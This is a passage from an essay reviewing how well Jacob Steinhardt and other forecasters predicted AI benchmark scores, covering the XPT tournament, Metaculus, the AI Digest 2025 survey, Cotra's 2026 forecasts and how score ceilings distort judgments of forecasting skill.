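Steinhardt was too hard on himself in one respect. His median forecast for a year in which a large lab made an effort was a 21-point gain, slightly more than the actual gain. Looking back, he recalled saying that a 14-point gain was easy to imagine, and concluded that more of his list had come true than he expected. But 14 points was his 25th percentile for such a year.

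His best estimate was of the gain from a better way of choosing among attempts. He expected it to add 8 points, and the model from Lightman and colleagues added 8.6, though that model was disqualified. He was less successful at predicting the method, because he had doubted that anyone could easily build a good model for rating solutions to problems as varied as those in MATH.

On MMLU, Steinhardt expected the gains to come from general improvements to language models instead of work aimed at the test. He was right, since OpenAI used a standard prompt and no special tuning. He attributed most of the rise to scale. OpenAI's secrecy makes that hard to confirm, but its report helps rule out training on human feedback as the main cause. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before that training and 74.0% afterward.

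Steinhardt had also expected better chain-of-thought prompting to help on MMLU, but OpenAI's test didn't use it. He called this a near miss because the techniques were public and had worked on other benchmarks. Later results support him. McKay's *Microsoft Shares New Prompting Techniques to Push the Boundaries of Frontier AI Models* reports that Microsoft researchers used more elaborate prompts to raise GPT-4's MMLU score to 90.10%, 3.7 points above the score used to judge the forecasts.

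He drew four lessons for his next forecast:

- A new model can be worse than an old one in some ways, for example if it has had less training on mathematics.
- Training data can improve as well as model size.
- Companies may use many small tricks that they never report, and these can add up.
- Known improvements may go unused because nobody has got around to trying them.

The second and third are reasons to expect higher scores, and the first and fourth are reasons to expect lower ones. Together they support widening the distributions more than raising or lowering the median.

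The main strength of Steinhardt's review is that he had written down his reasons, with numbers, before the results came out, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and disagree with his grades. But he chose the 2023 figures himself after seeing the total, and his 2022 list was hard to prove wrong because he could have explained almost any result by picking the right items from it. Its highest estimates add up to a gain of 46 points, enough to bring the record to 96%.

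An outside reader with many forecasts to compare can learn more about where reasoning goes wrong than Steinhardt could from one forecaster and two results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* used the reasons that a few dozen participants gave in a later survey to try to explain why the median forecast on one benchmark was 20 points too low.

His reasoning about MATH also came close to looking much worse. He pointed out that the record score required OpenAI to release GPT-4 and someone to train it further on mathematics, and he didn't think it was obvious, even in hindsight, that both would happen. Without the further training, MATH would have seen little progress that year even though GPT-4 came out on time, an outcome he had given a 12% chance.

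## Do forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress?

Most forecasts of AI benchmark scores made in 2021 and 2022 were too low. Later forecasts have missed in both directions, and forecasters have overestimated some other measures of AI progress, such as computing power.

After the 2023 results, Steinhardt no longer thought that experts underestimated progress more than other forecasters did. He was more optimistic that experts could forecast well with some training and the right incentives. He also thought superforecasters were weaker on AI benchmarks than on other subjects because they expected too little progress.

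Some later accounts mix up his 2022 and 2023 views. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the 2023 results and adds that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, which was Steinhardt's impression from the year before. It also counts his MATH forecast as an underestimate, although the result fell at the 41st percentile of that forecast, slightly below his median. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. That may be true, but it can't be checked because nobody recorded the researchers' forecasts in the first year.

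Steinhardt explained the experts' better showing by selection and effort. If the experts who volunteer forecasts are unusually good, other experts' opinions are still unreliable. But almost any expert could improve if writing down a number for a small prize makes people think harder. The XPT results can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone in it had volunteered and had an incentive to be accurate.

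### Why were Hypermind's forecasts so low?

Low pay may have been part of the reason. The prize money averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast.

Hypermind's limit on the width of some forecasts was another possible cause. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guessed there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the 2022 result without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that Minerva's score would still have been above his 95th percentile.

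A reader of the 2023 post asked Steinhardt whether some of Hypermind's forecasts dated from 2021 and had never been updated. Old forecasts can't have mattered much on MATH, where the crowd's median forecast for June 2023 had risen from 21% to 64.1%. On MMLU, they could have lowered the median, and so could the current scores displayed on the site.

Steinhardt later suggested that the contest's forecasters weren't especially good at AI questions, or weren't trying hard enough. Open Philanthropy had funded the contest, and he guessed that without its involvement he would have used Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, instead of Hypermind.

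But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a single forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, whose software didn't limit how wide a distribution could be. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH in 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Better pay, software and forecasters hadn't prevented this first surprise. These explanations fit the 2023 miss on MMLU better, since Metaculus and Steinhardt avoided that one.

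### Low medians and narrow ranges

A forecaster whose medians are too low should expect more progress, while one whose ranges are too narrow should admit to more uncertainty. A single surprise is often not enough to tell which correction is needed, but a series of results can be. If results keep landing in the upper half of the forecasts, the medians are too low. If they often land outside the 90% intervals, but about equally above and below, the ranges are too narrow.

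Hypermind's 2023 median forecast for MMLU was far too low, and its distribution left almost no room for such a large error. Steinhardt thought the main problem was low medians for the XPT's superforecasters and narrow ranges for its AI experts, but he made that judgment before the results were known.

### What happened to the tournament forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the forecasts on them. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI questions.

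| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, because the chance of any exact score is tiny. If so, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile for superforecasters and the 79th for experts, and the MMLU result was at the 93rd and the 75th. All three benchmark results would be inside both groups' 90% intervals, which suggests that on these tests the medians were too low but the ranges were wide enough. The Olympiad result would be outside the superforecasters' interval, which leaves only 5% at each end. If the figures instead give the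 probability of a band around each result, they can't be converted to percentiles, and a low figure could partly reflect a wide forecast.

On either reading, the experts gave more probability to what happened, as Steinhardt had expected. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

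The climate questions help explain why. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters thought machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts thought 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts' advantage may therefore come partly from a general tendency among experts to expect fast progress in the technology they study.

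The overall scores are a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI. Individual participants failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. That formula did well because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, but it would have missed badly on MATH, where the record soon rose by tens of points.

### Later scores on MATH

In his 2023 post, Steinhardt looked forward to the next round of results, but he doesn't appear to have published scores for the 2024 or 2025 forecasts. Metaculus closed its version of the MATH question in June 2025 and scheduled it to resolve that August, but its page lists the question as unresolved.

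The best substitute is Barnett's separate Metaculus question, which asked for the best MATH score by the start of 2025. The answer was 94.8%. Steinhardt's forecast for June 2024 had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. The record in June 2024 may have been lower than 94.8%, but even the score six months later was within his range. It was also just below the XPT experts' 95th percentile of 95% for 2024.

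The comparison is clearer for June 2025, because the record can't fall and so must have been at least 94.8% by then. Barnett's question also had a stricter rule on calculators than Steinhardt's contest, so a score that counted there should normally have counted in the contest too. Hypermind's 2021 median for June 2025 was 52%, at least 43 points too low. Minerva's release corrected most of this error, but the Metaculus median made just afterwards, in July 2022, was 88%, still at least 7 points too low.

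### Where forecasters expected too much

A larger set of questions gave a different result. Prieto looked at 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which each result fell. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with as many between 10 and 20 as between 80 and 90. Taken together, the results showed no detectable departure from an even spread.

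Metaculus's errors on the four kinds of questions partly canceled out. It underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of new papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, though possibly by chance. Prieto questioned whether all of these measures are informative about AI. One tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year depends on conference deadlines.

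Some of the forecasts were also too narrow. When Metaculus overestimated progress, the result was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar split between areas. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach various milestones. AI later progressed faster than they expected in language and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics, according to a 2023 article in Planned Obsolescence by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper. In a second survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, researchers thought it would be years before AI could write an essay for a high school history class.

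By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several such surprises. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, then asked 421 people to predict AI scores and other measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
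| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Three forecasts were too low by a noticeable or small margin, one was too high, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exact. People who explained their Cybench forecasts often expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. For SWE-bench Verified, participants instead had reasons to expect high scores. They knew that companies were working hard to raise them, and some pointed out that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they begin to climb.

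The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate, but it overstates how well respondents forecast, because errors in opposite directions largely canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterward.

The participants could also give 80% intervals, and between 127 and 149 of them gave valid ones for each benchmark. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81%, so the intervals for these benchmarks were about as wide as they should have been. But five results, several of them set by closely related models, are only a little more evidence than Steinhardt had.

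Participants did worse outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, which only 58% of the 80% intervals included. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. Participants overestimated public concern, however, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

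These forecasters were atypical. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their results show that people who expect rapid progress can forecast benchmarks fairly well, but not whether the superforecasters of 2022 can now do the same.

People who make bold public predictions tend to expect too much. *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed forecasts about that year and found that most overestimated AI. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, but the best score listed in the review is 37.2%. According to the review, people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, in which AI transforms the world within a few years, was also too fast. In *Grading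 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

### One forecaster's record since 2024

In January 2026, Cotra reviewed these 2025 forecasts in Planned Obsolescence and reported having overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey except FrontierMath. Cotra's revenue forecast of about $17 billion was much too low. Cotra noted that this was the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical usefulness.

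The same article included new forecasts for the end of 2026, one of them for the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI abilities. A system has a time horizon of five hours if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours. In January the longest time horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

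By February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra traced part of the error to the choice of trend. If the time horizon starts at 5 hours and doubles every d months, after a year it will be 5 × 2^(12/d) hours. The available data supported several values of d:

- The trend from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling about every 7 months, gives 16 hours.
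- The trend since 2024, with a doubling in just under 4 months, gives 43 hours.
- The trend in 2025 alone, with a doubling every 3.5 months, gives 54 hours.

Cotra had mostly relied on the slowest trend, so the 80th percentile of the forecast, 40 hours, was lower than either faster trend implied. Steinhardt had faced a similar choice in 2022 when he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier pace. In both cases, the forecast depends mainly on which past rate the forecaster believes will continue.

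Cotra had also listed ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed them in August. AI systems had done two of the five likelier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and earning perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably do a third, making a simple visual novel. Among the less likely tasks, Cotra thought AI had in spirit managed to produce a publishable mathematics paper, though it might not yet have been able to write the paper well enough by itself. AI was still far from being able to plan a 100-guest wedding.

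Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. The number of tasks completed is weaker evidence of faster progress. Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the more likely tasks and one of the others by December, and by mid-August it had completed about three and one. With more than four months left, those totals might well end up higher. Cotra also warned that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so fast progress on the list may overstate progress elsewhere.

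### Scores near the ceiling

We can learn less about forecasters from the later years of Steinhardt's contest than from the early ones, because test scores can't go above 100%. In practice the limit is lower, since some questions have errors. On MMLU, for example, some of the official answers are wrong, so a system that answered every question correctly would lose marks.

Forecasters could seem to have overcome their bias without having learned anything, because when scores are near their ceiling, large underestimates are impossible and small errors take little skill. Suppose 5% of MMLU's official answers are wrong, so the highest realistic score is about 95%. The record in June 2023 was 86.4%. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted the midpoint, 90.7%, for any later year and been at most 4.3 points off. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast for MMLU, after an hour of careful work by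 his research group, was off by 4.4 points.

Each point near the top of the scale also represents more progress. A system that scores 80.7% on MATH, Steinhardt's median forecast, gets 19.3% of the problems wrong. One that scores 94.8%, about 14 points higher, gets 5.2% wrong, which is nearly three quarters fewer errors.

Ceilings can cause overestimates too. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, and the models it has tested have together solved 87% of the problems. The survey's median forecast of 88% was therefore close to the practical limit, though Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explain why the record stopped at 80.9%. On RE-Bench, some participants predicted scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum.

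METR's time horizon has no upper limit, but it becomes hard to measure when a system can do most of the available tasks. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra explained that the 95% confidence interval around the model's 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's 20th percentile, median and 80th percentile forecasts for the end of the year all lie inside that range.
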